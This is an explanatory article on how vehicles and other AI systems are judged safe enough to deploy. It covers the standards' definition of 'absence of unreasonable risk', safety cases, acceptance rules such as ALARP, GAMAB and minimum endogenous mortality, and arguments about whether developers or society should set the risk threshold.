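# Absence of unreasonable risk: how AI systems are judged safe enough to deploy, and who sets the threshold

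## What "absence of unreasonable risk" means

Absence of unreasonable risk is the definition of safety that engineers use for road vehicles and some researchers apply to artificial intelligence (AI) in general. A system can meet this definition and still occasionally hurt someone. Cars, medicines and ladders all carry some danger, so engineers try to show that the danger left after every precaution is low enough for society to accept.

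The phrase comes from industry standards, which set out agreed ways of doing technical work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main ones for cars. Regulators also use the phrase throughout the United Nations and European Union rules for approving automated vehicles, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, makes it the top-level goal of the company's safety argument. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies the idea beyond vehicles, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

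### The chain of definitions in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction. It defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", and the meaning of that phrase depends on the standard's other definitions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets these out. Risk is the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. Harm is physical injury or damage to people. Severity is an estimate of how badly an event could hurt one or more people. A hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from a malfunction, and a hazardous event is a hazard together with the situation in which it occurs.

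Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard for no reason. The unwanted braking is the hazard. On an empty street at walking pace, it will probably hurt nobody. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, it becomes a hazardous event, and the risk depends on how often that combination occurs and how bad the resulting injuries are. For each hazard, the engineer rates the severity, the exposure (how often the car is in such a situation) and the controllability (how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time). Together, these ratings determine how much protection is needed against the hazard. Koopman and Widen point out that controllability is an awkward measure for a car with no driver, and Favarò and colleagues report that experts have yet to agree on how to count the vehicle's own reactions.

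Unreasonable risk is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can count, test or at least estimate everything else in the chain, but no crash test can measure what a society holds to be right. The definition contains no number, no named judge and no way to tell a valid moral concept from an invalid one. Because it depends on context, the answer need not be the same for all vehicles. People may accept a risk from an ambulance on an emergency call that they would not accept from a taxi.

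### Systems that fail without breaking

In ISO 26262, a malfunction is a failure or a behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen see an unstated assumption in this definition that a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. The assumption is doubtful for an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. If the training data contained too few people in yellow clothes, the software may fail to recognise a construction worker in a yellow jacket who is directing traffic, even though nothing in the cameras or computer has broken.

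ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with cases of this kind. It keeps the older definitions of risk and unreasonable risk and applies them to two kinds of "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as a missing rule for what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can have no effect for years until a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun on a wet road. ISO (2022) states in the introduction that an acceptable level of safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from every hazard, whether a failure or an insufficiency causes it.

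Developers keep searching for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. They check whether they have reached that goal using an acceptance criterion and a validation target. An acceptance criterion is a test that stands for the absence of unreasonable risk, such as a maximum rate of collisions. A validation target is the value the developer must reach to argue that the system meets the criterion, such as a number of test kilometres without a collision.

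All of this applies within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and places the developer designed the system for. Koopman and Widen object that this limit made more sense when a human was in charge. A pilot is expected to stay out of a storm, but a driverless car has to detect that the rain has become too heavy and respond appropriately.

A further document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and less settled than a full standard.) The document describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures,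 because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology moves so fast. Each project therefore has to make its own argument. The specification also leaves out hazard and risk analysis, which belongs to the engineers responsible for the vehicle as a whole.

That division of labour leaves a gap, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Society is concerned about people hurt on the road, while the engineer who trains a pedestrian detector needs a permitted error rate for it. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated that concern into an error rate, and the paper argues that this hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. A large language model inside a vehicle could also respond too slowly and delay the steering. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines this danger and finds the solutions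 in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

### Two other wordings

Standards for toys, machines and medical equipment also have to define safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, advises the committees that write them; the IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical technology. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as harm to people. The guide calls for reviewing the tolerable level whenever new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable, so a risk can become intolerable without increasing. Besides social values, the guide lists the demands on the product, its fitness for purpose and its cost-effectiveness as considerations in setting the tolerable level.

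UL 4600 comes from UL, an American standards organisation, and covers products that operate without human supervision. It considers a product safe if the risk remaining after all mitigation is acceptable for the whole "item", as defined in the safety case, a written argument that the system is safe. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) extends the item beyond the vehicle to the infrastructure, services and support processes on which the vehicle's safety might rely. UL 4600 gives no figure for acceptable risk, and UL says the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and no requirements for ethical release decisions. The standard leaves whoever writes the safety case to decide how much risk is too much, a question that ISO 26262 and Guide 51 refer to society.

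As of December 2026, the current editions are ISO 26262 (2018), ISO 21448 (2022), Guide 51 (2014) and UL 4600 (2023). ISO has sent its members a draft third edition of the software part of ISO 26262. It is also preparing a second edition of ISO 21448. The summary of that edition keeps the same definition of the goal. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

### Absolute and relative safety

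Outside engineering, "safe" often means free of all risk. Nolte and colleagues distinguish this absolute notion of safety from a relative one, on which some risk remains but not too much. They find the absolute notion in the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines safe as not in danger or at risk, and something close to it in German legal writing. The standards all use the relative notion. ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats the absolute reading as a public misunderstanding and advises writers to avoid the words "safe" and "safety" where they can. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers may take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains.

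A car that never left the garage would satisfy the absolute notion of safety, but it would be useless. Developers can always make a car on the road a little safer by having it drive more hesitantly, but this reduces mobility, and they cannot foresee everything that will happen on a public road. Nolte and colleagues conclude that rules written with absolute safety in mind will leave developers unsure what the law requires or, in the worst case, keep the technology off the road.

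But relative safety also has a weakness. Two people can both insist that driverless cars must be "safe" without noticing that they have very different numbers of deaths in mind.

### Single hazards and total risk

People who agree on a number can still disagree about what it applies to. According to Koopman and Widen, engineers in the car industry usually identify the hazards, analyse the risk of each and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, then treat the vehicle as safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks.

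Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a car has ten hazards, and that each may cause at most 1 serious injury per 100 million kilometres. The engineers estimate 0.8 for every one of them, so all ten pass. The total is then

10 × 0.8 = 8 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres.

If society would accept no more than 5 from the car as a whole, the car is unacceptable, although every item on the engineers' list has a tick beside it. (The addition holds even when the hazards influence one another, provided that the engineers count each injury under one hazard only.)

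Whether a system meets a limit on single hazards also depends on how finely the engineers divide them. "Hits a pedestrian" fails at 1.6, but if the engineers split it into "hits a pedestrian by day" and "hits a pedestrian at night", at 0.8 each, both pass, though the car has not changed. A limit on the total avoids this problem, but it can allow one large hazard if the others are small. With nine hazards at 0.1 and a tenth at 3.5, the total is 4.4, which is below the limit of 5, even though the tenth is more than three times the limit for a single hazard. There is a good case for using both limits.

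One way to control the total is to tighten the limit on each hazard. Ten hazards stay under a total of 5 if each is kept under 0.5, and a hundred do if each is kept under 0.05. This works only if somebody knows how many hazards there are. Koopman and Widen argue that public roads may present a very large number of hazards that are each very rare, and that many may still be undiscovered when the car goes on sale. UL 4600 strongly recommends summing the risk over the whole item. Koopman is not neutral on this point, because he drove the development of UL 4600 with UL (2020), but his involvement does not affect the arithmetic.

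### Two premises and a conclusion

With these terms in place, the claim that a system is safe enough to deploy has a simple logical form:

1. The residual risk of the system, in its stated use, is at most R.
2. The acceptance threshold for that use, the level of residual risk above which nobody may deploy the system, is T.
3. R lies below T, so no unreasonable risk remains.

The premise about R is empirical. Whether it is true depends on how the system behaves, and test drives, crash records and engineering analysis all provide evidence. The premise about T is a value judgement. Facts can inform it, such as what a safer design would cost or what risks people already live with, but facts alone cannot settle how much injury is worth accepting for cheaper taxi rides. The conclusion is reached by comparing two numbers, and the comparison is valid only if both refer to the same harms, in the same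 units, for the same system in the same setting.

Guide 51 has the same split. Risk analysis identifies the hazards and estimates the risk, and risk evaluation then determines whether that risk exceeds the tolerable level. Habli separates a measurable side of risk from the judgement of whether it is acceptable to the different people it affects. He also traces the classic definition of safety to William Lowrance's 1976 work.

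Keeping the premises apart helps in an argument. Another million test kilometres should not persuade someone who thinks T is too high, because the kilometres are only evidence about R. Similarly, a survey in which most people accept driverless cars may be evidence about T, but it cannot show that a given car's risk is low.

The separation is not complete. A driverless taxi that stops in the road when its system is uncertain may avoid a crash but delay a fire engine. R goes up if that delay counts as harm, but may not if harm is limited to injuries caused by a malfunction. Somebody has to decide which harms to include before anyone can measure them, and Habli even calls risk a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are hard to quantify.

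Deciding how sure engineers must be that the risk is at most T is a value judgement, as is setting T. Suppose that T is 5 and the engineers' best estimate of the risk is 3, but they have too little data to rule out 7. Whether the system passes depends on how sure they have to be, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

### The safety case

A safety case is the document or documents in which a developer sets out this argument and the evidence for it. UL 4600, borrowing from a British defence standard, defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Favarò and colleagues note that several industries used such arguments before the car industry did, often after a serious accident. ISO 26262 uses the term more narrowly, for an argument that covers only functional safety and draws its evidence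 from the documents engineers produce during development. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, ISO 5083, a newer document on automated driving, also ties the safety case to specific features and environments.

The argument usually has the shape of a tree. For a driverless shuttle bus on a university campus, the claim at the top might be that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on its route at up to 25 kilometres an hour. One branch below it supports the threshold, perhaps by citing a regulator's limit or the injury record of the bus that the shuttle replaces. Another supports the estimate of residual risk and divides into smaller claims about the brakes, the sensors and the behaviour at crossings, until each claim rests on a test result or an analysis. Assumptions, such as that the shuttle does not run in snow, are listed next to the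 claims that depend on them. If the university later wants a winter service, everyone can see that the threshold may still be sound but that the evidence about the brakes no longer suffices, because it came from dry roads.

The main appeal of a safety case is its openness. Habli argues that it lets outsiders examine reasoning that would otherwise stay implicit, ask whether the evidence is sufficient, and check who the assumptions hold for and under what conditions.

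A safety case can still rest on a poor argument. The developer normally writes it and, under UL 4600, also defines in it what "safe" means, so a single company may supply both R and T. A company can therefore comply with UL 4600 and still have chosen a threshold that the public would reject. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also assemble a safety case after the fact and include only what is favourable, and they published Waymo's method partly to counter this worry. Koopman and Widen would change the definition of "safe" so that a safety case has to show that the system meets a set of constraints, one of which is a limit on risk.

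The condition "for a given application in a given environment" is easy to meet for a campus shuttle but hard for a general-purpose AI model. Habli observes that developers of such models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or setting, and that businesses using the models for a particular purpose seldom have enough access to the models and their training data to estimate the likelihood of harm.

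## Rules for deciding how much risk is too much

ISO 26262 and UL 4600 give no figure for the acceptance threshold, and for a long time carmakers hardly needed one. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core* that as long as a human driver could overrule the assistance software, the driver's ability served as the measure of acceptable risk. An automated driving system has no such driver, so its manufacturer has to choose acceptance criteria and defend them.

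Engineers and regulators in mining, nuclear power and railways faced this problem earlier and worked out general rules for it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose using such rules to check the safety targets of systems that contain machine learning. However, different rules can lead to different conclusions about the same machine.

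### As low as reasonably practicable

In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Risk specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

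The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still works from this judgment. In symbols, a firm may reject a safety measure only if

C > d × B,

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and d is a factor greater than 1. HSE believes that d should grow with the size of the risk but has no formula for it. A firm cannot plead poverty, because HSE ignores the finances of the business. If several measures pass the test, the firm must choose the one that leaves the least risk.

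HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Most real decisions fall somewhere in between, and without a formula, a developer has little to show how much precaution is enough. HSE says its inspectors seldom need a formula because they can usually compare a firm's precautions with good practice that HSE has already recognised. This works for activities such as scaffolding, but new technology may have no recognised good practice. HSE then expects the firm to follow whatever guidance exists and to weigh, from first principles, the remaining risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The test is therefore still vague in the cases where developers most need guidance.

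Critics in the nuclear industry complain instead that ALARP makes people too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, told the British government in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that operators and regulators concentrate on reducing risk locally and often neglect cost and delay. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes the complaint that ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet that demands ever-lower risk levels".

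HSE's guidance rejects the idea that safety controls can only get stricter. Bringing an old plant up to modern standards may cost too much to be reasonably practicable, and firms may relax their controls if a hazard turns out to be smaller than people thought. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers similarly kept the principle but blamed the way the nuclear sector had interpreted it. Their example was a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation exposure from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources, or 130 times as much. They also announced that they would define "grossly disproportionate" in law for nuclear employers.

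The UK's highest court also criticised the gross disproportion test, calling it "an unjustified gloss" in 2011, according to Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. The taskforce proposed a plain test of proportionality instead, which would bring d down towards 1.

Excluding cost from the test causes other problems. European officials once insisted that medical device makers reduce risk "as far as possible", without considering economic factors. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined the effects of this policy because the first draft of the EU AI Act used the same words. The bodies that certify devices said they were unsure where risk reduction could stop, and some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

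### Britain's tolerability bands

The ALARP test sets no upper limit on risk, so a plant could pass it however many people it killed if every further precaution were far too expensive. HSE's tolerability framework adds limits. It began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, after which Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988 and extended the approach to workplace hazards in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

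The framework divides a person's yearly risk of death into three bands. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have not chosen it, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Anything in between is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). "Tolerable" means that society is willing to live with the risk for some benefit, though individuals may still object.

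HSE justifies the lowest figure by comparing it with a person's overall risk of death. Averaged over a lifetime, that risk is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra 1 in a million is one ten-thousandth of it. According to Risktec, a consultancy, HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because that was close to the risk people already ran in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing.

The upper limits look very lenient. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, about a twentieth of the limit for workers, and HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite". It says they were meant for the activities hardest to control, and that the duty to reduce risk continues below them. HSE also uses much stricter figures where safety is cheap. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would run a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million,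 a tenth of the general limit for the public, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little.

The bands remain in use, and HSE said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change their principles. Nuclear inspectors may soon apply the bands differently, since the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects to publish revised assessment principles in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

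### Cost-benefit analysis

Economists put harms and benefits into the same unit, money, and approve a project if the benefits are larger. To do this they need a value for a statistical life, which HSE calls the value of preventing a fatality. Suppose that the average person would pay £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. A group of 100,000 such people would together pay

100,000 × £10 = £1,000,000,

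and on average one fewer of them would die. HSE used this figure of about £1 million, at 2001 prices, which it took from the appraisal of road safety schemes. It doubled the figure for deaths from cancer, because it believed that people would pay more to avoid them.

Many people find it repugnant to put a price on life. HSE replies that the figure describes what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and is unrelated to what a court might award for a particular person's death. Defenders of the method add that decision-makers put a price on life even when they refuse to name one. A council that turns down a £3 million pedestrian crossing, knowing that it would probably save one life, has decided that £3 million is too much to spend for that benefit.

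HSE's treatment of future deaths is harder to defend. In 2001 it discounted future costs and benefits by 6% a year and raised the value of safety by 4% a year to allow for rising incomes. At these rates, preventing a death 30 years from now counts for about 56% as much as preventing one today. HSE accepted that such conventions might need another look for effects far in the future.

HSE's main reservation about cost-benefit analysis is that, like the ALARP test on its own, it sets no upper bound on risk. If the benefit to everyone else is large enough, the analysis can justify exposing a few people to almost any danger. HSE therefore uses it as one input to its decisions, so that it can also consider fairness.

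### Comparison with what came before

French railway engineers have a rule that needs no price for a life. GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good", and requires a new rail or metro system to be at least as safe as an equivalent existing one:

risk of new system ≤ risk of old system.

The European railway standard EN 50126 (1999) describes GAMAB alongside ALARP. The word "globally" lets designers accept, for example, a little more risk at the train doors if they remove at least as much at the level crossings.

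If the old system was dangerous, however, GAMAB allows the new one to be just as dangerous, and the rule can't be applied if there was no old system. The result also depends on which predecessor the developer picks. A driverless taxi compares well with the average human driver, since that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, but less well with a sober professional. Dong and colleagues suggest a version for machine learning in which the reference can be either a system without AI or human performance.

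Defenders of GAMAB answer that the record of a system in service is better evidence of what people will tolerate than a number from a formula. They can add that the standard tightens over time, because each improved system becomes the reference for the next. Both points are fair, but people may keep using a dangerous railway because they have no other way to get to work.

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport ministry, set a slightly stricter test than GAMAB. Under one of its ethical rules, the authorities cannot justify licensing automated systems unless the systems promise to cause less harm than human drivers, that is, "a positive balance of risks". A system exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore fail this test, although it would pass GAMAB. Engineers now call the requirement positive risk balance.

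Positive risk balance is easy to criticise by itself, because saving one life in ten thousand would satisfy it and a fall in total deaths can hide a rise among cyclists. The commission addresses this by treating a positive balance as a necessary condition and adding others. Its rules place the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations and forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. The word "promise" is another weak point, since a company can promise large safety gains before its cars have driven anywhere. But any rule that applies before deployment has to rely on an estimate of future crashes.

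### Minimum endogenous mortality

A further rule, which comes from Germany and also appears in EN 50126, works even for a technology with no predecessor. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the people least likely to die, children between 5 and 15. The standard takes their death rate in industrialised countries as 2 in 10,000 a year and requires that a new technical system should not add noticeably to it. On the assumption that a person deals with up to 20 technical systems at once, each may add a twentieth:

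2 in 10,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 100,000 deaths per person per year.

The starting figure of 200 deaths in a million per year is out of date. In British statistics that HSE published in 2001, the yearly death rate from all causes at ages 5 to 14 was well below that, at 145 in a million for boys and 115 in a million for girls. A twentieth of those rates is about 7 and 6 in a million, rather than 10. Taken literally, the rule would tighten whenever children's health improved, even if the cause, such as a new vaccine, had nothing to do with the safety of the train being judged.

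The number 20 is also a convention, and nobody has counted the systems. Engineers who use MEM can reply that every threshold contains some convention and that this one is at least stated openly. The rule also gives every individual the same protection, however profitable the system is. But it sets no separate limit on total deaths. In a country of 70 million people, a system that everyone used could kill 700 of them a year and still meet the limit of 1 in 100,000. EN 50126 partly addresses this by lowering the limit for systems that could kill very many people in one accident.

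### One system under all the rules

Suppose that a city wants to replace its buses with a driverless shuttle service. The service has a million users and kills 5 of them a year, whereas the buses killed 4. To keep the example simple, nobody else is at risk. With HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for a prevented death, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Limit for the shuttle, in deaths per million users a year | Result at 5 in a million |
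|---|---|---|
| MEM | 10 | Passes |
| GAMAB | 4 | Fails |
| Positive risk balance | Below 4 | Fails |
| ALARP with HSE's bands | 100, and as low as reasonably practicable below that | Passes only if further reduction would be grossly disproportionate |
| Cost-benefit analysis | None | Passes if the other net benefits exceed £1 a year per user |

The £1 in the last row is the value of the additional risk per user. One extra death a year is valued at £1 million, and there are a million users. If the shuttle saves the average user £20 a year in fares and time, it easily passes a cost-benefit test.

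The ALARP result depends on what else the operator could do. Suppose better sensors would prevent 2 of the 5 deaths, a benefit worth £2 million a year. If they cost £4 million a year, they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to buy them, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. The shuttle would then kill 3 in a million and pass every rule in the table. If the sensors cost £100 million a year, the operator could leave them out, and the shuttle would pass ALARP while killing more people than the buses did.

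An inspector might still ask why the city does not keep its buses. HSE does not accept a less protected option just because it is significantly cheaper, so the operator would have to show that keeping the buses would involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. In practice, this brings ALARP closer to GAMAB than it appears in the table.

### Why the rules disagree

Each rule compares the shuttle with a different baseline. MEM uses the death rate of children, GAMAB the old buses, and positive risk balance the human driver. ALARP uses whatever the operator could still do to make the shuttle safer. The result can therefore change even if the shuttle doesn't. If the buses had killed 6 in a million, the shuttle would pass both GAMAB and positive risk balance. If somebody invented a cheap sensor next year, the shuttle might no longer pass ALARP.

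The rules also differ on whose risk counts. HSE's bands and MEM protect the individual, and HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. GAMAB and positive risk balance, in their simplest form, compare totals. If the buses killed 3 passengers and 1 pedestrian a year, and an improved shuttle killed 1 passenger and 2 pedestrians, the total would fall from 4 to 3, but the risk to pedestrians, who may never ride in the shuttle, would double.

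Even the total number of deaths doesn't show how many people die in each accident. HSE believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. For a major industrial site, it treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A single incident can also count against a system regardless of its average record. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run such activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

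The deepest disagreement is about whether benefits can make up for harm. In cost-benefit analysis they always can, but under GAMAB and MEM the shuttle gets no credit for reaching villages that never had a bus. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis would say that such rules throw away real improvements in people's lives to avoid one death in a million, and supporters of GAMAB would answer that the person who dies may not have benefited.

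HSE tries to combine these views. It describes its upper limits as a matter of equity, meaning that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Below those limits, costs and benefits carry more weight, and good practice is the minimum in every band. Defenders of the framework see this combination as its main strength because each principle compensates for a weakness in the others. Somebody still has to decide where one principle gives way to the next, and HSE says those boundaries are the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation".

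## Why the acceptance threshold is a decision for society

HSE arrived at its limits through deliberation and negotiation. A company that builds driverless taxis could skip that process and choose a figure itself, as UL 4600 allows. Much of the case against leaving the choice to the company goes back to *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) by William Lowrance, an American scholar of science policy. Much as Guide 51 separates risk analysis from risk evaluation, Lowrance separated measuring risk, which is work for scientists, from judging safety, which he considered a matter of personal and political values.

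### Where technical expertise stops

Scientists welcomed the book partly because it left the measuring to them. In a Physics Today editorial, Davis (1976) wrote that only people with technical training can estimate risks definitively, and urged them to act as watchdogs for everyone else. This claim is about measuring risk, and it doesn't give engineers any special authority to set the threshold.

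Officials sometimes have a motive to blur the two tasks. *Politics and science in risk assessment* (Lippard, 2010) describes how Carol Browner, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, changed her defence of new ozone limits. In December 1996 she called them a question of judgement, not science. By March 1997 she was saying the opposite. American courts defer heavily to science, so a limit is harder to challenge once it counts as a scientific finding. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the politics of science, argued in 2003 that even technical policy-making has political foundations and that governments should be more open about them.

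Lowrance's distinction shows that test data cannot determine the threshold, but it leaves open whether the developer may choose it. Companies routinely make value judgements, such as how much comfort to give up for a cheaper seat, and customers who disagree can buy from another company. Showing that the developer should not choose the threshold also requires facts about who bears the risk and who profits from it.

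### Risk without consent

A driverless taxi puts nearby cyclists at risk without their consent, whereas its passenger at least chose to get in. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from this kind of case and argues that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, though other considerations can override it. It is difficult to say when they do.

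Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would not work. You could forbid me to drive in your town, I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, and the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". At the other extreme, a rule that allows any risk with a larger benefit would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. Hansson looks for a rule between these extremes by proposing one, finding a case where it fails and revising it.

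Hansson argues that a person may be exposed to a risk only if it is part of an equitable social system that benefits that person overall. A stricter rule, under which each risk must bring the exposed person a greater benefit, would end car traffic, because a stranger's driving endangers me and does me no good. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, so I accept your driving because I may drive too. People also exchange risks of different kinds. One person lives beside a factory whose product only others use, and uses a product whose factory endangers somebody else. To cover such chains, the rule has to be based on what the exposed person gains from the social system as a whole. The system must also be equitable, because otherwise one class could do all the dangerous work and end up barely better off than it would be outside society.

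A cyclist who never takes a taxi might still gain under this rule, if driverless taxis replaced more dangerous drivers. But if a company used a town only to test a service it sold elsewhere, the residents would have good reason to complain. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary. It sets no numerical threshold, and most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what counts as "equitable". But it requires a developer to justify exposing each person to the risk, not just show that the total risk is small. Whether the exposure is justified depends on what other risks that person already bears and what they receive in return, and a taxi company knows little about either.

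In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable to society only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. Economists often use a weaker test, which requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Fischhoff doubts that this will satisfy the losers, since the same people may lose every time.

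Fischhoff also objects to fixed limits on individual risk, such as one chance in a million for someone living at a plant's boundary, because two people can run the same risk when only one of them benefits from it. A middle-aged employee may choose to live there for the cheap housing and the short walk to work, while the child next door may live there because the parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived.

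### Harms hidden in a total

Hansson gives an example in which counting deaths leads to an uncomfortable answer. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one person is competent to repair it. If the managers send that person in, the probability that an explosion kills them is 0.9. If the managers release the gas outside instead, each of 10,000 neighbours runs a risk of 0.001. The expected numbers of deaths are

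repair: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

release: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

Minimising expected deaths requires sending in the repairer. Hansson concludes only that a rational manager may do so but may also refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

There is still a serious argument for judging risks by expected totals. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, they will actually save about 100 people each year, because chance evens out over so many crashes. Hansson accepts this reasoning for car safety equipment. It is weaker for rare events, where chance doesn't even out, and it fails for a nuclear war, which can't be averaged with other events. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can add that a method may be useful even if it doesn't settle the decision. Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, examines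 objections to it as a formal, an economic and an ethical method, and finds that none of them destroys its value as a tool.

### The developer's interest

Suppose that waiting six months would let a taxi company prevent two deaths but cost it £50 million in revenue. The lost revenue would appear in full in the company's accounts, but the deaths would appear only to the extent that courts, insurers and angry customers made the company pay for them. A conscientious manager might still choose to wait, but the company would have a financial incentive to set a laxer threshold.

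Developers know their systems better than anyone, and they have an incentive to be careful because one notorious crash can ruin a company. But that incentive is strongest when a harm is visible and easy to trace, and competition weakens it. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model requires caution and then moved them as competitive pressure grew.

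In October 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as believing that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Every rule for acceptable risk accepts some bad things, so as a general statement this is hard to fault. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, found no evidence that one company had ever asked the public what level of risk it would accept.

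### Acceptance and acceptability

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer cannot treat a product's millions of users as proof that the public finds its risk acceptable. The paper is about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory and will sometimes act against human values, however well they are designed. Drawing on the philosopher Behnam Taebi, it separates social acceptance, the fact that people put up with a technology, from ethical acceptability, which requires a good reason why they should. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative.

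Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a remaining risk is justified depends on its size, who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. They also want the risk to be limited, which depends on whether the damage can be repaired as well as on its probability and severity. A frequent failure may be tolerable if the damage is easy to repair, but a low probability does not excuse an irreversible catastrophe. Finally, the judgement must stay open to revision. Their example is a playground that was safe until hotter summers made the equipment hot enough to burn children.

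These conditions are sensible, but they leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. Somebody "can" justify the decision to tolerate a risk publicly, as the conditions require, only if the justification succeeds, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it does. A public that can wrongly accept a risk can also wrongly reject one.

### The case for expert judgement

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for years that people who picture a vivid disaster tend to react to the image and give little thought to how likely the disaster is, a habit he calls probability neglect. A politician who responds to their fear may spend heavily on a tiny danger and ignore a larger, less dramatic one. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he proposes giving specialists and cost-benefit analysis a larger role, within a democratic system, as a check on such reactions.

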